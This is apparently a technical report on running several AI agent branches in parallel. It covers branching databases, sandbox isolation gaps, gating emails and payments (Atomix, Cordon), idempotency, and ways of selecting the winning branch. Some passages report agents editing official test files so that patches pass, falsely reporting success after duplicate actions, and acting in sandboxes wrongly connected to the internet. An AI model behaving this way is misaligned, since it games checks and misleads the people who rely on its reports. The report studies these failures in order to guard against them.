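A database that fits inside the container needs no special treatment. A large one takes too long to copy in full for every branch. PostgreSQL can copy a database quickly on a copy-on-write file system, but no one can be connected to the original during the copy.

Some newer databases have branching built in. Neon keeps a log of every change, and a branch is a marked position in that log. The branch shares everything before the mark and adds its own changes after it. Dolt stores data in a tree, much as Git stores code. A new branch is a pointer to the top of the tree, and a change copies only the parts of the tree that lead to the changed data. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small database for web browsers in which a branch is a point in time. The branch includes all data from before that time plus its own changes, which it either merges into the main version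 or drops.

For BranchBench, DAPLab ran Neon, Dolt, two other branching services (TigerData and Xata) and two features of ordinary PostgreSQL through five workloads. In each step, the benchmark creates a branch, changes data in it and runs queries, and in most workloads it may then delete the branch. The workloads are:

- Software development: agents add features that change the structure of the database and fill in new data.
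- Failure reproduction: an agent looks for the past transaction that caused an error by replaying part of the history in one branch after another.
- Data cleaning: agents try different corrections for missing or suspicious values and compare them.
- Monte Carlo tree search: an agent plans which warehouse should fill each order, with one level of branches per order.
- Simulation: the agent plays out 1,000 possible futures of the stock, each in its own branch.

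Each workload had two hours, and no system finished all five. Neon and Dolt were the two that could run the most while creating branches reasonably fast:

| Workload | Steps planned | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
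| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

Neon failed because its cloud service allows only 20 live branches at a time. It gives each branch its own server, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to create. Dolt runs all branches on one server and creates them almost instantly, but reads slow down as branches and changes accumulate. In the simulation, reads became so slow that Dolt didn't shut down properly at the time limit, and the researchers couldn't recover a step count.

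Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Part of Neon's delay came from reaching its cloud service over the network, whereas the researchers ran Dolt on their own server. TigerData and Xata took far longer than Neon to create branches, and the researchers left them out of the later speed tests. Describing these results, Ang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, write that many systems needed "seconds or minutes" to allocate a branch. TigerData finished only failure reproduction, and Xata finished nothing, partly because the company switched off the researchers' access during the experiments.

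PostgreSQL's quick copies and its transactions that can be rolled back could each run two of the five workloads, failure reproduction and simulation, where the benchmark deletes every branch as soon as it has been evaluated. Neither feature could run the other three, which keep branches and return to them. A builder who only tries one change at a time and undoes it if it fails may therefore not need a branching database.

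These failures matter less for best-of-K than the table suggests. A team that runs three or even ten branches stays below Neon's limit and far below the numbers that overwhelmed Dolt. Some services take minutes to create a branch, which would cause delays at any K, but mostly at the start of a run.

Committing is a bigger problem for a small K. Neon can't merge a branch back into its parent, so the shop would have to switch over to the winning branch or repeat that branch's changes on the original. Switching over is safe only if the original hasn't changed since the branch was created. BranchFS guarantees that by freezing the folder, but a shop can't stop taking orders for nine minutes while agents work on a bug. BranchBench assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it doesn't address this problem. It is probably best to discard the winning branch's data, keep only the script that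 made the changes, and run that script on the live database after the code has passed review. The script should first pass its tests again on a fresh copy, because newer orders may contain cases that the old copy lacked.

### When isolation fails without an error

A gap in the isolation often produces a believable test result instead of an error message. Suppose the three branches use worktrees, and Branch B starts its server first. Branch A's server can't get port 8000 and quits, so Branch A's tests run against Branch B's server instead. They pass because of Branch B's extra cent, and the selector gets a passing result for Branch A even though Branch A's code wasn't tested.

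Open connections cause similar confusion. Ang and colleagues describe an agent working in a Python session connected to a database. If the system branches only the session, both copies keep writing to the same database, and each copy's changes affect the other. If it branches only the database, the session still holds the old table structure. The agent may then conclude that a good plan has failed when an outdated column name caused the error.

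File changes can also escape a branch through symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that BranchFS doesn't confine changes made through links that point to a full path outside the branch. If the shop's settings folder is such a link, editing the settings in Branch C changes the real settings for every branch, and discarding Branch C doesn't restore them.

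Tests can also leave temporary files and cached results in the branch that runs them, which affect the next test. This matters most in a tree search, where later branches inherit these leftovers. To remove them, DeltaBox saves the state before a test, records the result, and then restores the saved state.

The network is the easiest boundary to get wrong because a sandbox connected to the internet can look the same from the inside as an isolated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that testers told Anthropic's models they were in simulations without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the open internet. These were security tests, not best-of-K runs, but a branch with the same misconfiguration could act on real systems while its builder believed that every action could be discarded.

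A builder can check for most of these gaps before the first real run. The builder starts two branches and, in one of them, writes a file, edits the settings, installs a package, starts a server on the usual port, adds a row to the database and tries to load an outside web page. The other branch and the original should show none of the changes, and the page should fail to load if the branches are meant to be offline. The builder then discards that branch and looks for programs that are still running. The check is worth repeating whenever someone changes the setup file, since one copied database address is enough to connect all the branches again.

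## Emails, payments and other effects outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot doesn't recall Branch C's email, reverse a bank transfer or cancel a hotel booking. Research on agents has mostly neglected this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

A system that branches can either let an action with outside effects happen and offset it later if the branch loses (compensation), or hold the action until the branch has won (gating). Each method fails for some actions, so the system has to choose between them based on the type of action.

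### Which effects can wait

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, choose between compensation and gating by asking whether a later action can undo the effect and whether the system can delay it. Their program, also called Atomix, sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a builder writes a short adapter that declares what the tool touches and which class its effects belong to:

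| Class | Example | While the branch runs | If the branch wins | If the branch loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Holding a refundable flight | Happens at once | Stands | System cancels it |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel with a cancellation fee | Happens at once | Stands | System cancels it, but the fee remains |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits in a private staging area | System applies it | System deletes it |
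| Irreversible | Sending an email or a bank transfer | Waits at the adapter | System carries it out | System deletes the request |

The system delays both bufferable and irreversible effects, but releasing an irreversible one too early is harder to correct. The system can restore the old version of a local file it overwrote too early, whereas after sending an email too early it can only send another.

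Whether an action is reversible often depends on the specific call rather than the tool. A booking tool may offer one room that is refundable until Friday and another that is never refundable. If the builder labels the whole tool "reversible", an agent will eventually book a non-refundable room in a branch that is not committed.

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system's confidence in a prediction could replace safety labels in deciding which actions to run early. In its simulation, a system ran predicted tool calls before checking them. In each stream of 400 calls, running everything early produced 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running unsafe calls early only when the prediction closely matched an earlier request produced 40, and holding back every call labelled unsafe produced none.

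The number of wrong unsafe calls run early is zero by construction, because the gate never runs unsafe calls early. The more useful result is that the gate delayed about 41 correct calls per stream. Song and colleagues also found, on data from a tool-calling benchmark, that wrong predictions could score as high as 0.9995 on similarity to the request, so no confidence threshold would reliably have caught them.

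### Compensation and its limits

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long job split into steps, each with an action that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the third, second and first. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on this idea. SagaLLM has a language model write the offsetting actions when it constructs the workflow, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of the actions taken so far.

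An ordinary saga uses compensation only when something goes wrong. With K branches, compensation is routine because K − 1 branches are discarded even when nothing fails, so the weaknesses of compensation matter more.

A compensation is a new action, not a reversal of the old one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that it needs its own permission and can fail. If a hotel's reply to a booking request never arrives, the system doesn't know whether there is a booking to cancel. Looking up the booking may not settle this, because the request may still be on its way.

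Other people can also see and react to an action before the system offsets it. A hotel may turn away another guest while a losing branch holds the last room. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since. If Branch 1 changes the date of a car reservation and Branch 2 then adds a child seat, restoring the original reservation also removes the seat.

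Some compensations will fail, so the system at least has to report any effects that remain. Atomix marks the effects of a discarded branch as clean, leaked or unresolved. In a test with deliberately induced compensation failures, 43 of 600 transactions left residue, and Atomix reported all 43. With this reporting switched off, the system marked another 600 transactions as clean, although 36 of them had left residue.

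### Four branches book one trip

A variant of Atomix's travel example shows how the classes work together. A traveller needs three nights in Lisbon for a conference, and four branches each try a different combination of flight, hotel and car. Flights and cars are free to cancel today. Each hotel takes a $200 deposit and keeps $30 of it if the guest cancels. Each branch ends by emailing the traveller's arrival time to the conference organizer.

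1. Explore: each branch makes its three reservations for real and receives real booking numbers. The traveller now has four flights, four hotel rooms and four cars, with $800 in deposits on one card. The four emails wait at the gate.
2. Select: the selector picks Branch 2.
3. Discard: the system deletes the other three emails and makes nine cancellations, working backward through each losing branch. Three hotels keep $30 each.
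4. Commit: Branch 2's reservations stand, and the system sends its email.

The organizer receives one email, and the traveller pays $90 more than for a single run. The extra fees for K branches are (K − 1) × $30, so ten branches would cost an extra $270. If the selector rejects all four plans, the traveller pays $120 and has no trip.

The chance of a leftover booking grows too. If each cancellation independently fails 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of nine fails is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

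The branches also aren't fully isolated while they run, because they charge the same card and book from the same limited supply. If the card has only $700 of credit left, the fourth hotel's deposit is declined, and the selector receives a failed plan that would have worked alone. If the best flight has only one seat left, a losing branch may be holding it when the winning branch needs it.

Another design lets the branches search and compare prices but not book, and the agent makes the reservations only after the selector picks a plan. This avoids the fees and the duplicate bookings, but a room may sell out in the meantime. For ordinary travel this is probably the better design, with the next-best plan as a fallback.

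### Planning on a placeholder

Holding every action until commit doesn't work when a branch needs an action's result to continue. When Atomix holds a call, the agent receives a message that its request is in a queue. That is enough for the confirmation email, since the branch doesn't need a reply to it.

Suppose Branch 3 emails its hotel to ask whether guests can check in at 6 a.m. If the answer is no, the branch needs a different flight. The hotel can't reply while the email is held at the gate, so the branch has to guess. The selector then compares a plan based on a guess with plans based on real replies.

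A held call can also fail when the system releases it, for example because the address is wrong or the bank declines the transfer. By then the selector has already chosen the branch as though the call would succeed. If the placeholder looks like an ordinary success message, the agent may also report that it has sent an email that is still waiting.

A branch can sometimes get a real answer without the permanent effect by taking a weaker action, such as holding a seat instead of buying it or authorizing a card payment without collecting the money. Some services offer this as a formal sequence called try-confirm-cancel, in which the caller makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it.

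Where no weaker action exists, the system can run its selector early. It picks the best branch so far, sends that branch's question and waits for the reply. It can then continue with that branch alone or fork again from the new state. This loses some of the benefit of comparing finished work, but the remaining steps are based on the actual reply.

### How Atomix commits a branch

A branch may be ready to commit while other work on the same data is unfinished, or after that data has changed. Atomix therefore separates running a tool from making its effects final. It treats each branch as a transaction, a group of reads and effects that must settle together, and handles it in six steps:

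1. Open: the branch receives a number that gives its place in the order of work.
2. Record: whenever the branch reads or changes something, the adapter records which resource it touched. For a read, it also records the resource's current version.
3. Seal: once no calls are still running, the program in charge of the branches closes the record. If a late call tries to add to it, Atomix aborts the branch.
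4. Wait: the branch waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
5. Check for stale reads: if anything the branch read has since changed, Atomix aborts the branch and schedules a retry.
6. Commit or discard: Atomix carries out the held actions of a winning branch. For a losing branch, it deletes them and compensates for whatever has already happened.

The condition for the fourth step is

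frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

where R(T) is everything that branch T read or changed, and e(T) is the highest order number in its record. When frontier(r) reaches some number, all work on r with a lower number has finished. With competing branches, the frontier advances only after the selector has chosen a winner and every loser has finished cleaning up.

Agents that wait their turn still need the stale-read check. Suppose one agent has number 5 and wants to cancel an order, while another has number 6 and wants to change the order's delivery address. Both read version 3 of the order. The second agent finishes before the first but has to wait until the first cancels the order, which becomes version 4. The second agent can then proceed, but its plan is still based on version 3. The version check detects the change, and the agent retries from the cancelled order.

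Mohammadi and colleagues ran this kind of conflict 100 times with four agents. The full procedure produced no contradictory results. Without the version check, there were 4.87 contradictions per run, almost as many as with no protection (4.97). Locking the order for the whole workflow also prevented every contradiction, but agents then waited 112 milliseconds on average. If a real language model were planning between the read and the write, the wait would last as long as the planning.

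In best-of-K, a stale read can also make the selector's choice out of date. If a room's price changes while the branches run, the winning branch has to retry and may produce a different plan. That plan was never compared with the others, so the selector should probably run again.

### How many emails escaped

To test the gate, Mohammadi and colleagues connected a scripted workflow to a real mail and web endpoint and created five situations in which an email should not go out. The branch lost, a tool failed, a read went stale, a final check vetoed the result, or a call timed out. Each method faced each situation 100 times:

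| Method | Emails sent by losing branches | Emails sent across all five situations |
|---|---|---|
| Gating with Atomix | 0 of 100 | 0 of 500 |
| Compensation alone | 100 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 0 of 100 | 200 of 500 |
| No protection | 100 of 100 | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email mislabelled | 100 of 100 | 300 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to, so the gate didn't succeed by blocking everything. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero after the researchers wrote code to guard the email tool, so the result supports gating in general. Atomix needs less code per tool, about 17 lines compared with roughly 30 and 50 for the other two.

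Checkpoint and replay restores the workflow to a saved point and runs it again. It leaked emails after tool failures and timeouts because the second run sent them again. It leaked none from losing branches, but the paper doesn't explain how those emails stayed unsent, so this result doesn't show that restoring a checkpoint can recall a sent email.

A second experiment varied the number of branches, K. Without gating, losing branches leaked 200 emails at K = 2, 600 at K = 4, 1,400 at K = 8 and 3,000 at K = 16. The paper labels these figures as rates per 1,000 attempts, but they look more like counts, since each setting had 200 trials and one email per losing branch would give exactly these totals, 200 × (K − 1). Gating stopped all leaks at every K and added an average of 0.17 milliseconds at K = 4 and about 1 millisecond at K = 16, although roughly one commit in a hundred at K = 16 took 23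 milliseconds or longer.

These branching tests used a controlled benchmark, not live agents pursuing competing plans. Atomix's main tests with live agents measured recovery from failing tools. On retail tasks from τ-bench, with 30% of tool calls failing, an agent based on GPT-4.1 finished 57% of tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoint and replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the other methods, it finished 0% to 7% cleanly. So there is strong evidence that a gate stops a losing branch's email, but nobody has yet shown how well live agents plan when some of the replies they receive are placeholders.

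### Wrong labels and half-finished commits

The gate works only if the label is right. In a separate test of labelling errors, mislabelling the effect class let 17 irreversible effects through in 200 trials. Describing a tool's resources too narrowly let through 66 conflicts in 200 trials, because Atomix didn't detect that two calls touched the same thing. Describing them too broadly caused no errors, though it can make unrelated work wait. When a builder is unsure, it is safer to describe resources broadly and label effects irreversible.

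Branch C's email would be hard to label correctly because it came from the checkout script rather than an email tool. Atomix controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, and an adapter on the command-line tool receives only a request to run a script. For a coding agent, it is safer to block the branch's network access or connect the shop's test environment to a fake mail server that stores messages without sending them.

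Even correct labels don't help when a winning branch has two irreversible effects, such as buying a non-refundable ticket and emailing the organizer. Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it stops and records which one went out. Software between an agent and its tools can't guarantee that both happen or neither does. That would require the airline and the mail service to support a shared commit protocol, which ordinary web services don't. The builder can still choose the order, and buying the ticket first is better because a missing email is easier to fix than an email about a flight nobody has booked.

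Gating also doesn't check whether the winning branch did good work, so Branch B's one-cent patch would commit as easily as Branch A's repair. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 commits that broke the rules of the task. It made all 22 permanent, and this changed only when they added a separate check.

### Sending the winner's email only once

Releasing a held payment or email requires a network call. If the call times out, the system can't determine whether the action happened. Trying again may charge the traveller twice, and giving up may leave the room unpaid for.

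The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models and six simulated services that sometimes failed mid-request.

When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the stronger models repeated it in just 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. Giving every write an optional key cut duplicates from 28% to 4% overall. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Agents' own reports were also unreliable, since they reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

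Li studied retries in a single run, not competing branches. While the four branches explore, each hotel booking needs its own key. If all four shared a key, a service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe would reject the second booking because its details differ from the first. At commit, the system should create one key for each held action and reuse it on every retry.

An idempotency key only prevents duplicate actions, so a wrong action can still take effect once. Song and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, where a second deletion changes nothing but the first may already have been a mistake. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) is more permissive and allows a write to run early if a corrected run would overwrite it. That makes sense when the system reruns the same step with better input. In best-of-K, the system doesn't rerun a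 losing branch, so that branch's write stays unless the winning branch happens to change the same record.

### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix controls when a branch's effects are released. Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether they should be released. It holds outgoing actions in an "effect outbox" and makes file changes in a private copy. The outbox records each action's destination and content, along with the earlier results it came from. Cordon checks all of this together before it releases anything.

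In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

Chen and colleagues built 45 multi-step workflows, each with a risky action. An unprotected agent carried out the action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as output filters and per-tool rules, stopped 14 in time, noticed five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Because the same team wrote the workflows and Cordon's rules, this result shows that Cordon can enforce rules of this kind, but not that it would catch every risk in real use. Cordon did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks. The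 agent solved 90.0% of a τ-bench subset with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and solved every task in a Terminal-Bench subset in both cases.

Human approval was the main delay, raising the average workflow time from 26 to 31 seconds when people approved every risky action. Cordon's tests included no parallel branches, but an outbox should work well with them because, if approval comes after selection, a person reviews one email instead of four.

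Cordon also partly solves the problem of Branch C's script. It runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, and a tool that declares a need for access can reach only approved addresses. After a crash, Cordon doesn't retry an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Reads that leave something behind

Reading is less safe than builders tend to assume, because the outside service receives every query. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent looks up tenancy law, which it needs, but also starts searches for available apartments, eviction law and personal loans, then abandons them. The companies that received those searches have already recorded them and can infer money trouble that the user never mentioned.

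In the experiment, a language model played the part of such a company and tried to pick the hidden topic of each of 30 tasks. It succeeded 44% of the time when it saw only the calls the agent needed, and 97% of the time when it also saw the abandoned calls. Allowing only read-only tools left the figure at 97%, and deleting records afterward didn't help either. Changing the calls before they left did help. Rewriting sensitive queries in general terms lowered the figure to 53%, and sending them to a local substitute lowered it to 42%.

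The experiment studied calls made early by guessing what an agent would do next. Losing branches also make calls that are later abandoned, and these may reveal more because each branch carries out its whole plan.

Reads can also have effects outside the sandbox. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists tool budgets among the things that concurrent agents can conflict over. Suppose a travel site allows 100 searches a minute and each branch makes 30. Three branches stay within the limit, but a fourth exceeds it and causes errors unrelated to the quality of its plan. A one-time login code is worse, because the first branch to use it locks out the others. Opening a "confirm your booking" link looks like a read but may complete a purchase. Researchers have barely measured these effects, so builders have to check each tool for them.

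One partial remedy is to log in and run the common searches before the fork, then give every branch the saved results. This uses less of the limit and reveals less to outsiders. It doesn't help with the different queries that each branch sends later.

### Tasks to keep in a single branch

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution* forbids running an action early, however large the expected benefit, unless the action is read-only, safe to overwrite or possible to hold back. The same rule suits competing branches, where any other action must wait until one branch is chosen. A task is unsuitable for branching if an action that must wait comes early and everything after it depends on the result.

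If four branches negotiated with the same landlord, they would send four conflicting offers, and the landlord's reply to one would depend on the other offers. Trades large enough to move a market and experiments on the only available sample have the same problem. A selector cannot repair the outcome, because each branch has changed the conditions the others face.

Tasks on unfamiliar websites are also poor candidates for parallel plans. Nobody can label a button correctly without knowing what it does, and Atomix's adapter for web browsing has no general way to undo a click. Choosing among proposed actions one step at a time is safer there because the system never carries out the rejected ones. Sensitive questions about health or debt are also better kept to one trajectory, unless the searches can stay on the user's machine.

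For other tasks, the only objection is cost. In the Lisbon example, if the best of four plans saves the traveller an average of $60 compared with a single attempt, it isn't worth paying $90 in cancellation fees to find it.

Most of these tasks still have a part that can be branched safely. For example, four branches can each study the rental market and draft an opening offer. The selector picks one offer, and the agent sends it and conducts the rest of the negotiation in a single trajectory.

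## Choosing the winning branch

Branch A's repair and Branch B's one-cent patch both pass the shop's test suite, so the suite alone isn't enough to choose between them. Running more branches won't help without a way to recognize the right one.

A simple way to rate a selector is by the share of the possible gain it delivers. Suppose a single run solves 60% of tasks, and coverage with K branches is 80%. A random choice would score 60% and a perfect selector 80%, so a selector that scores 65% delivers a quarter of the possible gain. The selectors described below deliver between 0% and about 70% of it.

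| Selector | What it sees | Main cost | How a wrong branch gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | What the code does in the cases they cover | Machine time | It fails only in cases that no test covers |
| Tests an agent writes | What the code does in cases the agent thought of | An extra agent run, then machine time | The tests repeat the agent's misunderstanding, or don't run |
| Rubric | The patch, next to a list of requirements | An agent run to write the list, then grading each branch | The list omits the requirement that the branch breaks |
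| Trained verifier | The patch, and often the whole trajectory | Training, then a model call per branch | It looks like patches that were right in the training data |
| Language-model judge | Whatever text or images the builder supplies | One or more calls per branch, pair or group | Its record sounds convincing |
| Person | Anything they choose to open | Their time | They skim, or trust the agent's summary |

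The selectors are listed roughly from most to least trustworthy, because the first two kinds run the code while the next three mostly read about it. A person comes last because of cost, not worse judgment. The order is only a rule of thumb, since rubrics chose better patches than agent-written tests did in the comparison below.

### Tests and rubrics

Existing tests have the advantage that they predate every branch, so no branch could influence them. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets of tests that coding benchmarks use: tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it, and tests that passed before and must still pass. A team's own suite consists mostly of the second kind, so it is better at detecting that a patch broke something than at confirming that it fixed a new bug.

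A branch may also change the tests, since an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests stored next to it. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected agent runs as training data and threw out every run that had modified an official test file. A selector can avoid the problem by running a clean copy of the tests that no branch can write to.

Where no test covers the bug, an agent can write some, or it can write a rubric, which is a weighted list of requirements. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared the two. In their method, an agent first explores the code, then lists what a good patch must do. Each requirement gets a weight w from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A language model then reads a patch and gives each requirement a score s of 0 or 1, and the patch's total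 is

S = Σ w·s / Σ w

For the invoicing bug, a rubric might check whether the program rounds only the total (weight 3), whether the fix works for any number of discounted items (3), whether the patch leaves the tests alone (2), and whether it changes few other files (1). Branch A fails only the last criterion, because other parts of the program relied on the rounded prices and also had to change. It scores 8/9, or 0.89. Branch B meets only the last two criteria and scores 3/9, or 0.33.

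The researchers generated 16 patches for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified with two models, then let each selector pick one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, rubrics and reference patches, and GPT-5 did the grading. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed:

| Selector (K = 16) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
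| Tests an agent wrote | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own reference patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Model's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Best available | 51.4 | 65.6 |

For the stronger model, the rubric recovered 56% of the gap and the agent-written tests recovered 36%. The tests did little better than picking the patch that most resembled the others, which requires no understanding of the bug. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating tests that both run in the project's environment and separate good patches from bad ones. A test that every patch passes, or every patch fails, doesn't help choose between them.

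The writer and the grader were much stronger models than the agents whose patches they assessed, so the rubric's advantage may shrink when a frontier model has to check its own work. Rubrics can also be too rigid. Human-written repairs averaged above 0.8 but sometimes lost points for changing a different part of the code than the rubric specified.

### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier is a model that estimates whether an attempt succeeded. It learns to do this from many past attempts labeled as successes or failures. Many verifiers output "yes" or "no", and the system uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Verifiers take little compute to run and need no working test environment.

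Ludwig and colleagues tested four openly available verifiers on 32 attempts per bug from their own coding agent, SWE-HERO. The agent's largest version fixed 60.1% of SWE-bench Verified in an average run and had coverage of 79.8%. The verifiers' picks fixed between 63.8% and 64.6%, so even the best verifier recovered less than a quarter of the gap. One verifier did slightly worse in its 30-billion-parameter version than in its 8-billion-parameter version. The gap between the selected and the best available patch also widened as K grew, because new attempts added correct patches faster than the verifiers could find them.

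Verifiers that predict what the tests would do have scored better. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to write a predicted test report for a patch and then judge the patch from that report. With K = 8, its picks raised success from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two of the verifiers that Ludwig and colleagues used reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. *SWE-Master*, from an overlapping team, also used simulated feedback, and its success rose from 61.4% to 70.8% with K = 8. Always picking the best available attempt would have given 76.2%, so its picks closed 64% of the gap.

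The *SWE-World* verifier bases its report on what the paper calls the "evaluation context". If this includes the benchmark's own tests, the verifier has information that a team fixing a new bug would lack.

A verifier can also go out of date, because it learns from one agent's mistakes and a newer agent makes different ones. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to both write and compare solutions. The model chose better when it was trained on the solutions it was currently writing than on a fixed set collected beforehand.

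### Behavior Judge

A desktop task leaves no patch to read, and usually there is no test for it either. This is the case for which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Behavior Judge, the selector behind their OSWorld results. A run can include a hundred screenshots, and most of them have no bearing on whether the task succeeded. The system therefore turns each run into a list of facts before it compares anything:

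1. It takes the screenshot from just before each action. For a click or drag, it marks the exact spot.
2. It takes another screenshot three seconds after the action and adds an enlarged view of the area around the pointer.
3. A model compares the two and writes down what changed. If the agent believes it saved a file but its click missed the button, the list will show that nothing happened.
4. A judge receives the user's request and all K lists, each with the first and last screenshots of its run. It answers a single multiple-choice question, which run is best, and has to cite facts from the lists.

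This method produced the rise from 62.6% to 69.9% with GPT-5 and K = 10. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, success rose from 49.8% to 60.2%. The lists of changes account for a good part of that gain. When the judge chose among the same GPT-5 Mini runs using other inputs, success was 55.0% with a short summary of each run, 56.0% with screenshots alone, and 56.8% with a caption for every screenshot.

These figures don't show what desktop agents can do today, because GPT-5 is several generations old. They are also hard to compare with current single-run scores. NVIDIA, for example, now tests its models on a revised release, OSWorld-Verified, and reports an average that includes partial credit.

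In the 159 tasks where the choice mattered, the judge picked a successful run 78.4% of the time. OSWorld decides success with scripts that accept only one predefined solution, so the researchers manually checked the 35 picks that the scripts had rejected. They judged most of them correct, which raised the accuracy to 92.8%. This figure is probably a little too high, since they didn't look for bad picks that the scripts had accepted.

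Twelve real mistakes remained. Eight came from errors in the lists. In one photo-editing task, for example, the model missed a minus sign and recorded a color setting of −17 as 17. In the other four, the judge preferred a run with a richer description. One of these tasks was to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A", which the agent could do by writing code or using the mouse. In one run, its code hid the rows, and the agent confirmed the result and stopped. In another, the agent didn't notice that its code had worked and tried to hide the rows again by hand. The judge chose the second run. Clumsy work with the mouse produces a long, reasonable-sounding list compared with the short one left by code that finishes a task in one step.

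The quality of the judge matters a great deal. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, which solved 33.3% of tasks in a single run. Success rose to 40.9% when the same model wrote the lists and chose among ten runs, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both jobs. A strong judge is affordable here because judging costs much less than the runs themselves. With GPT-5 throughout, a run cost 72 cents on average, its list 11 cents, and the final comparison of ten lists 3 cents.

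### One at a time, in pairs or all together

Scoring each branch alone is the simplest method. It takes K calls, and the system can score each branch as soon as it finishes. But a judge with nothing to compare against tends to give everything a high mark. In one programming problem that Singh and colleagues examined, 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave 12 of them 10 out of 10.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, to score each run separately from 1 to 5, and broke ties at random. On the GPT-5 Mini runs, it gave a slight improvement at around K = 4, then levelled off and fell. At K = 10 it achieved 50.4%, compared with 49.8% for an average run and 60.2% for Behavior Judge.

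Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test of comparing candidates in pairs against scoring them one at a time, using the same model, information and 1-to-10 scale for both. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and then judged them from the bug report and the patches alone. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, scoring patches one at a time fixed 28.3%, and comparing them in pairs fixed 33.3%.

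Their method, V1, uses the size of each win as well as the result. When the judge rates patches i and j at rᵢ and rⱼ, the comparison gets the weight

w = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

where τ is a small minimum that stops close calls from counting for nothing. A patch's score is the weighted share of its comparisons that it wins, and a tie counts as half a win. A patch that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 scores 0.86, whereas simply counting wins would give it 0.5.

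Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 16 branches make 120 pairs. V1 first compares each branch with a few others, then uses the remaining comparisons on branches with similar scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does with players. On one set of programming problems, 48 comparisons chosen this way gave 76.3% correct answers, compared with 72.5% for 48 random ones.

Judges also tend to favor the candidate in a particular position, either first or second. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) counters this by arranging the branches in a random ring and comparing neighbors, so that each branch appears once in each position. The branches that do best become "pivots", and every other branch is then compared only with them. With 20 branches and two pivots, this takes at most 57 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

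The third arrangement gives the judge all the branches in one call, as Behavior Judge does. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared this with pairwise matches in which each winner met the next run. With four runs, the single call reached 68.0% and the matches 63.7%. With five, the scores were 66.9% and 66.0%. But with two runs, where both methods make the same single comparison, the scores still differed by about two points (64.7% and 62.8%). Differences of that size are probably noise, and the safest conclusion is that one call does about as well and costs less.

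Comparing all the runs at once works only while they fit into one prompt. Lists of facts from ten runs fit easily, but the screenshots from ten runs didn't, so the screenshot version of the judge saw only five images from each run. For long coding trajectories, comparing two runs at a time may be the only practical option.

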